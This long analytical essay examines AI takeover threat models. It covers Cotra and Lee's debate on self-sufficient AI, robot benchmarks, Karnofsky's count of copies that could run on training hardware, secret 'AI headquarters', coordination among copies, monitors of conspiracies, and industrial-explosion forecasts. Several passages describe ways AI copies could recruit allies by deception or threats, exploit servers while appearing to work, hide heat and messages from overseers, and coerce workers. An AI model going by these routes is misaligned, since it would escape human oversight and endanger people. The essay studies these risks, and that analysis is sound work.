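Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did key physical jobs. The systems might also manipulate or coerce some of those people into building whatever was missing, perhaps in secret. One LessWrong reader expects the cheapest and quickest route to independence for a power-seeking AI to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

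AI systems' need for human workers would protect fewer people than it might seem to. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and even 80 million would be only about 1% of humanity. Those workers depend on farmers, doctors and others, so AI systems would need more people than that, but possibly still far fewer than everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which describes itself as very speculative, predicts that a takeover by AI systems with bad goals would kill a large fraction of people but would be unlikely to cause literal extinction.

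An AI that depends on human workers could still harm them by mistake. Another LessWrong reader describes an outcome more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war, in which an AI agent imitates the villainous AIs of fiction without thinking through the consequences. It seizes a large share of the world's computing, communications and power, and does enormous damage to humanity. When the system later needs maintenance, it can't reach anyone who could do it. The reader worries about this case because it requires a less capable system than a successful takeover does, so it could come sooner.

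Someone else in the discussion replies that a system able to kill everyone at once would surely be competent enough to foresee the problem, and that Yudkowsky's scenario already assumes the AI has secured its independence. This seems right about the scenario. But the same person is unsure, because AI systems have so far combined narrow superhuman abilities with very inhuman ways of failing. A system could be brilliant at designing a pathogen and careless about planning the upkeep of a power grid. The suicide argument is therefore most reassuring about systems that plan well, and only until they can replace human workers.

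### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026 Cotra proposed defining that point as the arrival of *self-sufficient AI*, a set of AI systems and supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra links this milestone to extinction for the same reason as AI Impacts, and the research organisation RAND also lists survival without human maintainers among the things an AI would need.

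Just to keep running, AI systems would need swarms of robots to repair their power supply, chips and buildings. Making more copies would be easy at first, because the systems could train smaller models to do the same work or improve their software so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres to house the chips and power plants to run them. Over longer periods, the systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

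The definition of self-sufficiency is stricter than the suicide argument requires. AI systems that could keep their hardware running for thirty years but couldn't yet build a chip factory would not meet it. They would still have thirty years to work on the factory, and systems willing to take risks might accept that.

Ability alone isn't enough for self-sufficiency. If people were still building and maintaining power plants when they all died, an AI that knew how to do it with robots might not have the robots. Cotra counts this as an advantage of the definition, since forecasters must consider adoption as well as capability. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry faces little regulation and likes new technology. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of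 the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

A later Planned Obsolescence post helps explain why that would be so hard to tell. Cotra defines *adequacy* as the point when machines can first produce anything in a sector without people. Farm machinery multiplies harvests many times over, but output would still fall to zero if people stopped farming. *Parity* comes later, when removing the AI systems would slow a sector more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. Bare self-sufficiency needs something close to adequacy across the whole chain that makes and runs AI hardware. The share of work already automated is a poor guide to this, because a chain that is 99% automated can still stop completely without the people who do the last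 1%.

### The forecasts of Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it existing within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

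Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly taken longer than expected. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, though Lee can't think of a major hardware breakthrough they lacked. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

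Lee argues that humanoid robots have much worse hands than humans and break down too often. Human hands have a great many touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot isn't worth having if a motor in its elbow wears out every week and it has to go back to the factory.

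Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful very quickly. By her rough figures, manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps 10,000 a year. She asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, it would be right to extrapolate that growth. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts, but said the repair problem would remain.

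If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, the total built would pass 10 million in ten years, 100 million in 14 and a billion in 17, counting any that had worn out. Lee thinks going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years, which is about the same. So the two largely agree on how fast manufacturing could grow, but disagree about whether the robots of 2026 count as the start of the trend. Lee's median of fifty years leaves room for about three decades of other obstacles before or during the expansion.

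One of those obstacles could be knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. The problem is especially serious for AI because so much production depends on one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, but Cotra says TSMC remains the bottleneck for making them.

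Cotra gives two reasons why this may matter less in ten years. Companies will have trained AI systems to do many of these jobs, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet demand and anything that helps it expand is profitable. AI systems may also have become good enough at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders how much factories would gain from more automation, since machines probably do most of the routine work already and people are there largely to fix them. If he's right, the remaining jobs are the ones a self-sufficient AI would most need to take over, but companies have the least commercial reason to automate them.

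The same problem comes up across the economy. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised robots that do 95% to 99% of a job cheaply and hiring a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. This makes business sense, but it never removes the person. The remaining tasks are also scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there gets stuck. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will take over these odd jobs all at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training on a very broad range of text.

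Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. These could take over the work without anyone copying the human hand or the present chip industry. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but thinks the new technology might take decades to develop. They disagree here about how quickly a system far more intelligent than people could invent new technology, and evidence about robots isn't very relevant to that.

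### What robots could do by late 2026

Evidence is mixed on whether robots are limited mainly by their AI or by their hardware. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them remotely. If so, their hardware wasn't what kept them from doing the job on their own. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* also credits most of the recent progress in robotics to better AI models, although it describes their capabilities as still very limited.

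However, serving drinks demands less of a robot's hands than repairing machinery does. The human hand has about two dozen independent movements and 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. Some robot hands have as many as 27 movements, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but nobody has made sensors that small durable enough for heavy use. Durability matters even more if there are no people to replace worn fingertips. No robot hand comes close to the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

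General-purpose language models can now control robots to some extent. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested nine models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This is a reasonable small-scale test of what Cotra hopes for, a system that learns an unfamiliar job by trial and error.

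In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse while avoiding packages. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the models broke a dish after being told it was fragile. A robot like this could patrol a data centre and find the rack with a warning light, but it would be likely to damage the equipment inside.

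Some of these failures might be quick to fix. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra controlled physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five out of ten attempts. With software that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Even so, the Understanding Robots article *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* finds that Astra is far too slow for most tasks, because it pauses for seconds to work out its next movement. The model is also too large to run inside a robot, so a repair robot would depend on a connection to the data centre it was supposed to repair.

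Specialised systems do better in real factories. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them on trays in the order each vehicle needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in what the company calls a pilot. Unattended maintenance would also include a lot of fetching and sorting parts, but this is only one task, and a factory has people nearby who can correct the robots' mistakes.

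A 96% success rate is also less impressive for long jobs. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would complete a 50-step repair 13% of the time. At 99% per step it would complete the repair 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. Robots that notice and correct their own errors would do much better, and the ones at Mercedes-Benz did fill some gaps in the trays by themselves.

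Robots' Last Exam, a test published on 28 November 2026, measured how well AI models complete long jobs. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, in *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*, describes 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. When the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When they had to use a simulated robot with a body and two arms, none of the nine models completed any. Fable completed 46 of 80 tasks when the testers split the work into short pieces and prepared the starting position for each. The models can do many of the individual steps, but they usually fail to combine them into a finished job, and controlling a realistic body makes this harder.

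*Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's review of robot abilities (Rivière and Denain, 2026), has the closest evidence on data centre maintenance. It looked for a robot that could connect the cables inside a desktop computer's case, where space is tight and it is hard to see. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted the whole job. Robots had plugged cables into easily accessible ports, and the Chinese battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability for humanoids that insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. Rivière and Denain consider robots' difficulty in transferring skills to new objects a bigger problem than their speed. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day, whereas a robot trained on one lock or one shoe has rarely been shown to handle another.

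The most reliable robots they found illustrate Lee's point about the last 1%. Warehouse robots are over 99% reliable at moving goods. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows items on shelves, calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes by itself, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to move it into place first.

A gigawatt data centre would need a lot of maintenance. At 1.7 kW per chip, a gigawatt powers nearly 600,000 chips, and with an average lifetime of six years, around 270 would fail every day. An AI system could leave the failed chips in place and slowly lose computing power. But it would have to repair or replace a failed coolant pump or transformer, because one such failure can stop thousands of chips. Data centres could become easier for robots to maintain. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor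 hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A company that built a data centre this way to save on wages would also make AI less dependent on human workers.

Investors are betting that the robots will improve. Construction Physics reports that NEURA Robotics raised $1.4 billion and Figure AI $1 billion, and that Unitree raised about $900 million by going public. However, many humanoid bodies come from China, and according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. A ban would slow the spread of humanoids in the United States, which has many of the largest AI data centres.

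### How many people the machines need

Full self-sufficiency would be a late milestone, and Cotra expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. She wants someone to map everything that sustains the current AI population, including the power plants, machines and workers, and work out how many people could die today without affecting that population. She guesses that AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee seemed to agree. She wants to see how that number changes over time.

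The number of human workers an AI needs determines how hard it would be to secure them. AI Impacts' reply about coercion is fairly convincing while the AI needs tens of millions of workers living all over the world, but it gets weaker as the number falls. Cotra distinguishes between needing a million people, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000, and says that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group that the AI had coerced, or that had willingly joined it, could be enough. An AI could reach that point long before it could do without human workers entirely.

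The skills the workers need matter too. An AI that needs experienced chip engineers has to win over particular people, most of whom would be hard to replace. Cotra describes an alternative in which the AI has all the expertise and directs unskilled people who wear head cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people went along with it, which he hopes they wouldn't. He rejects the idea that a thousand people would be enough, or even several thousand alongside millions of robots. He estimates that the AI would need tens of millions, because the jobs that still need a person are in so many different places, but he isn't sure and says it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

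A LessWrong essay, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, suggests a simpler measure, which is how often people must intervene to keep data centres, power plants and long-distance optical networks working. Operators could probably collect this from their maintenance records. A data centre that ran for a year without a technician's visit would be a warning sign, although the records wouldn't cover the mines and chip factories that supply its replacement parts.

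## The claim that many copies on existing hardware would be enough

If people keep maintaining the data centres, AI systems could take over before robots can do that work. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that they could also do so before becoming superintelligent. Karnofsky wrote in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that systems with ordinary human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

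Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do whatever a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes so much hardware that its owner could then run several hundred million copies on the same machines. The copies could earn money as programmers, scientists and traders to rent more machines, and could find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions. If the copies joined forces against people, humanity would face an opponent with similar skills and numbers. He compares them to skilled inhabitants of another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks people would be right to worry about such an attack.

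He deliberately leaves motives aside. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep designing systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then to consider who would win. So the essay assumes that the copies would act together and discusses what they could do.

### Where the hundreds of millions come from

The figure depends on training taking far more computation than running:

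copies that can run for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year.

Karnofsky's inputs, which he gives in a footnote, are adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation a human-level system would need partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. Then:

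10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

10¹⁶ s ÷ 3.2 × 10⁷ s per year ≈ 300 million years of work.

The computation used to train the system could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. A company that trained the system over a year would have enough hardware to run about 300 million. If it did the same training in three months, its hardware would be four times as fast and could run 1.2 billion.

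The arithmetic is right, but Karnofsky was projecting to about 2036, and both of his inputs differ tenfold from Cotra's central estimates in the direction that gives more copies. Cotra's central estimates are 10¹⁵ operations per second to run a copy and 10²⁹ operations available to train a system in 2036. Dividing the second by the first gives 10¹⁴ seconds of running time, enough to run about 3 million copies for a year. They would still outnumber the US armed forces, but that is a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his, because they make training require much more computation. The system would then arrive later, when its owner had far more hardware.

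The formula implies that the more computation a human-level system takes to train, the more copies its owner can run on the day it is finished. If training took around 10²⁶ operations, as it did for recent leading models, the same amount of computation would run only about 32,000 copies for a year at 10¹⁴ operations per second each. However, AI companies own much more hardware than one training run needs, and copies that earned money could rent more from others. The formula gives the starting population, and after that the limit is how much hardware exists and how much of it the copies can get.

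*The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a similar scenario with a much earlier date. Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, which he says matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world might slow it down. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should make of a country of 50 million such people. A million copies working at 50 times human speed would do about as much work as that country.

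Amodei's copies are also much more capable than Karnofsky's. Each is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is close to superintelligence, so one can agree with Amodei without believing that ordinary human ability would be enough. Amodei thinks the copies would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. His doubts are mostly about whether they would, and he rejects the idea that training inevitably produces systems that seek power.

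### Hardware that people supply for profit

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies buy the chips, pay for the electricity and run as many copies as they can because the copies make money, so the copies don't have to seize or build anything at first. Over time, AI systems help to run businesses and perhaps operate cars, factory robots and military drones. They mostly behave well while their numbers grow, and wait to revolt until they have a real chance of succeeding. A few systems get caught causing trouble, but not enough to make the world stop using AI.

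People would still run the power plants in this scenario, so the copies' dependence on human workers would matter only if the copies wanted to kill everyone.

Karnofsky argues that AI copies could act in the physical world without bodies of their own. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after a takeover, operate robots and weapons remotely, and pay for things with money from research or trading. Amodei adds that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots. He also notes that people already do many things for someone they have never met. This seems right for tasks a customer can arrange by email, such as renting an office or ordering laboratory supplies. It is less convincing for fighting a war, because the allies would have to keep obeying after they found out what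 they were part of.

Karnofsky concedes that the copies would be vulnerable if everyone could see that they were trying to defeat humanity. People could then attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are, which would drastically reduce the number of copies. To avoid this, he says, the copies would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories.

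Karnofsky suggests several ways the copies could get a headquarters. Human allies could buy the property in their own names. The copies could exploit security holes in a company's servers while appearing to work on the company's projects. They might also make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky presents these as examples and calls all of this speculative.

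He suggests that a huge population could live in a small space, possibly underground. At 10¹³ operations per joule, Forethought's figure for current chips, each of his copies would draw at least 10 W, so 300 million would draw at least 3 GW. That is about three times the capacity of the largest AI campus in November 2026, and all of it would turn into detectable heat. A million copies would need 10 MW, which is much easier to pass off as an ordinary business's use. So a secret headquarters could probably run many copies, but most of the population would have to stay in known data centres, at least until chips became much more efficient.

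Running fewer copies wouldn't necessarily make people safe. Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately gives human-level AI only a tiny share of its computing hardware. The rest would be available to any system that escaped, a situation the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped copy could break into enough servers to run a few more, recruit some allies and rent machines in their names, all of which might look to outsiders like a small trading firm. Given the state of computer security, Karnofsky thinks one system able to do this would be enough to worry about.

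### Whether copies can work as a team

Karnofsky says little about how the copies would coordinate, beyond a footnote saying that they could open email accounts and write to each other. But coordination is harder than communication. Large organisations have had email for decades and still lose track of what their own departments are doing.

Copies of one model can cooperate poorly, even when told to cooperate. One might expect them to cooperate better than people, since they have the same training and could often guess what the others would do. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with a simple game. Ten copies of the same model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to finish a task. They could ask one another for pieces, and there was no penalty for sharing them. Every copy was told to cooperate and maximise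 the group's total revenue. Copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79% as many tasks as perfect play would allow. Copies of OpenAI's o3 managed 17%, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the game to find out what had gone wrong. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request for information, but 15% when software made the requests and the copies only had to answer them. The copies knew how to finish tasks but didn't share information, and the written reasoning of poorly performing models often included a deliberate decision to withhold it. A small bonus for sharing helped such models a lot. The game gave each copy its own revenue, which may have encouraged competition, and all the models date from 2025. Even so, the result counts against assuming that copies will cooperate because they are copies.

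Larger teams have had other problems. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent that sees all the information for a task with teams whose members each see part of it. Teams of two performed 15% to 49% worse than the single agent, and teams of 50 performed 80% to 100% worse on the harder tasks. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found diminishing returns from adding copies of one model, which they traced to the effort of coordinating. Much seems to depend on who divides up the work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams with tasks assigned in advance sped up roughly as computing theory predicts, but teams that organised themselves ran into conflicting versions, extra messages and delays from slow members.

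The best results so far, by a wide margin, come from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

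Their early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, two of the group's members built the platform with two collaborators. Prove2Me kept a shared map of how the theorems depended on one another, so an agent could look up what still needed proving. Tianyi Peng, one of the builders, also occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

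Two months later, a much larger team of agents reproduced the proof without the platform or the researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers did this in 28.7 hours using general-purpose tools, mainly a shared database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first and took a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes).

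People still did much of the setup. They appointed the lead agent, chose the 60 statements to prove, sketched the route in a sentence, and supplied definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier project. Their software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. The agents had a newer model and a head start, so the ninefold gain in speed can't all come from having more of them. Hardware was also a constraint. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore got its own virtual machine.

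Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof, by around 100 mathematicians, filled about 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work went beyond translating the proof into Lean, because it also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

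These projects show that agents can divide up a task far too large for any one of them and fit the pieces back together. The improvement between September and November also suggests that the poor results with older models may not last. But a formal proof suits a big team unusually well, because the work splits into pieces with exact specifications and a computer rejects any wrong piece before others build on it. A team trying to take over a country would have no such checker, would face opponents, and would need to hide its messages from the people who own the machines. In the 1,000-agent experiment, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents coordinated through a database that their developers had provided and could read. Nobody has shown that a team of this size could organise itself in secret.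 Karnofsky's population would also be 300,000 times larger, although it might need only a small fraction of its members to do the planning.

### Whether they would all be on the same side

Even copies that work well together may work for different people. Several companies and governments will probably have advanced AI, and their systems could check one another. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, because the two sides are then AI and humanity. That is true, but it repeats his initial assumption and gives no reason to doubt that rival systems would stay loyal to rival owners.

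Amodei argues that people differ enormously, but AI companies share many of their methods for training models and shaping their behaviour, and those methods could fail everywhere in the same way. He adds that training costs so much that nearly all systems might be built from a handful of base models, and that if attacking is easier than defending, a few bad copies might do great damage even if most are good.

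There is some evidence that models do fail together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small open model bet on the answers to factual questions. Where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, they calculate how many independent forecasters a group of *N* copies is worth:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ).

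The measured correlation between copies was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With the same correlation, 300 million copies would still be equivalent to about 1.4, because the number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. The market of ten copies did no better than one copy answering alone. Much of the correlation came from a training step that teaches models to favor the kinds of answers people like.

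This would be a handicap for an AI uprising. If one copy wrongly concluded that the time had come to act, most of the others would probably make the same mistake, so asking them for a second opinion wouldn't help. The handicap affects judgement more than labour, though. The 1,000 agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem were useful because they did different things, and Lean caught their errors regardless of how many agreed.

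Shared errors also weaken the defence. If a company uses one copy to watch another, both may miss the same problem. Using models from different companies helps, but only partly. When Begin and colleagues mixed models, the correlation fell to 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, finds that errors are more alike among models from the same company and among more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how varied a group of models is. These findings concern wrong answers, and models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share a wish to seize power. The findings support Amodei's worry about common flaws, but they don't show that those flaws would lead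 models to pursue the same goal.

Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is more hopeful about the balance of power. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, and many of them might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents could collude and leave humanity out. Kraus answers that making AI systems loyal may be easier than they think, and that it might not have to work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion. Cheap, fast models could also monitor other systems' memories, outputs and emails for signs of a plot. Millions of conspirators would have to get many messages past these monitors, and any loyal agent among them could expose the plot. This is probably the best reason to doubt that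 a large population would act together, although it depends on the monitors not sharing the conspirators' faults.

Rivalry between governments could also divide the copies. Karnofsky's story begins with one company and a fleet of copies doing research and trading, but a government that saw such a fleet coming might take control of it or try to sabotage a rival's. The hardware might then run weapons research and surveillance for opposing states, each watching for intrusions by the other's systems. That would make a single worldwide AI force harder to assemble, but it could also make each system more dangerous, since a state afraid of falling behind would have less time to test what it had built. To protect its AI from attack, a state might even give the copies most of what they would want from a headquarters in Karnofsky's story, by putting the servers in a fortified site with its own power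 supply and few outsiders allowed in.

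## The claim that machines could quickly build their own industry

A fortified data centre with its own power supply would still get its fuel, spare parts and new chips from an economy that people run. That would change if machines could do all the work of building and maintaining other machines. Production would no longer depend on human workers, and some researchers expect it to grow so fast that they call this an *industrial explosion*. They agree that power plants, factories and chips limit what AI systems can do, but they think those limits would be overcome within years. They count those years from when robots can do all the work, which Cotra thinks may be less than ten years away and Lee thinks is more like fifty.

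Researchers try to estimate the *doubling time*, which is how long a stock such as robots or factories takes to double. An industry that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, compared with twofold if it takes ten years to double.

### From directed workers to very small machines

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to direct human workers at first, then run factories staffed by robots, and eventually build machines far smaller than today's. They call the work a rough research note, and some of its numbers are much better supported than others.

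Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction, much like Cotra's arrangement with head cameras and earpieces, could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
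| More manual workers | 2 | People move into physical work when AI takes over office jobs |

The three factors multiply to 12, which they round to 10. The figure for organisations may be too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series from 2026, Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving uses data in which a plant that outperforms 90% of its industry produces only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of the spread between good and bad plants to things AI could fix, such as management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. Multiplying the factors also assumes that there would be enough machines and materials for twice as many people to produce six times as much each. Tenfold therefore looks optimistic. Whatever its size, the gain happens only once, and people would still be doing the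 physical work.

The robot stage begins when machines can do all of that work, including making more robots. A large set of factories could together reproduce the whole set by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast the factories could reproduce at first, assuming today's machines and enough AI to control them.

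One way to estimate how quickly machines could build their own industry is to compare the annual output of factories with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note gives billions, evidently by mistake). If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. That estimate is too short in that it ignores construction time and the cost of labour. But robots could work day and night, and AI management might make the factories two to four times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of a year or less.

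The other way is to work out how soon a humanoid robot could earn the price of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. However, that price spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production, while an industry that doubled every year would have to pay for whole new factories out of one year's output. Including that cost raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one.

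The two methods agree, but each involves several rough adjustments that happen to cancel out. The note's main text gives about a year for the first doublings, while its appendix concludes with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, whereas the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high.

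Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Industries usually get cheaper with experience, and across the whole economy production has to double about three times before costs halve. If robots followed that pattern and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on, so that even an unlimited number of doublings would fit within six years. That is impossible, so something else would have to stop the growth. They guess that robot production would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, but the only figure they found for robots came from an investment firm that didn't provide its data.

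Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for the final stage on biology, where small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in number in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. They conclude that very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks. This is the most speculative of their estimates. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce in days, but the machines would also have to be able to build everything in a modern economy on instruction.

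A reader of Binder's series suggests a more modest version of the claim. Most industrial processes run about five times as fast if the equipment is a fifth of the size, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The reader calculates that a workshop of such machines could double in about five weeks and, once it had grown enough, build full-sized equipment. Nobody has built a self-reproducing workshop of any size.

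### Binder's estimate from input-output tables

The estimate for robot factories matters most, because it depends on no technology beyond robots that can replace workers. Binder has worked it out in far more detail than anyone else, in a project that Holden Karnofsky started. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains the approach for general readers.

An *input-output table* records what every industry buys from every other. Each column lists what one industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of its product, such as how many cents' worth of steel, electricity and glass go into a dollar's worth of cars. The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile the table, and Binder uses the one for 2017, which divides the economy into about 400 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The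 entries are in dollars, but with so many industries they follow physical quantities such as tonnes of steel fairly closely. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

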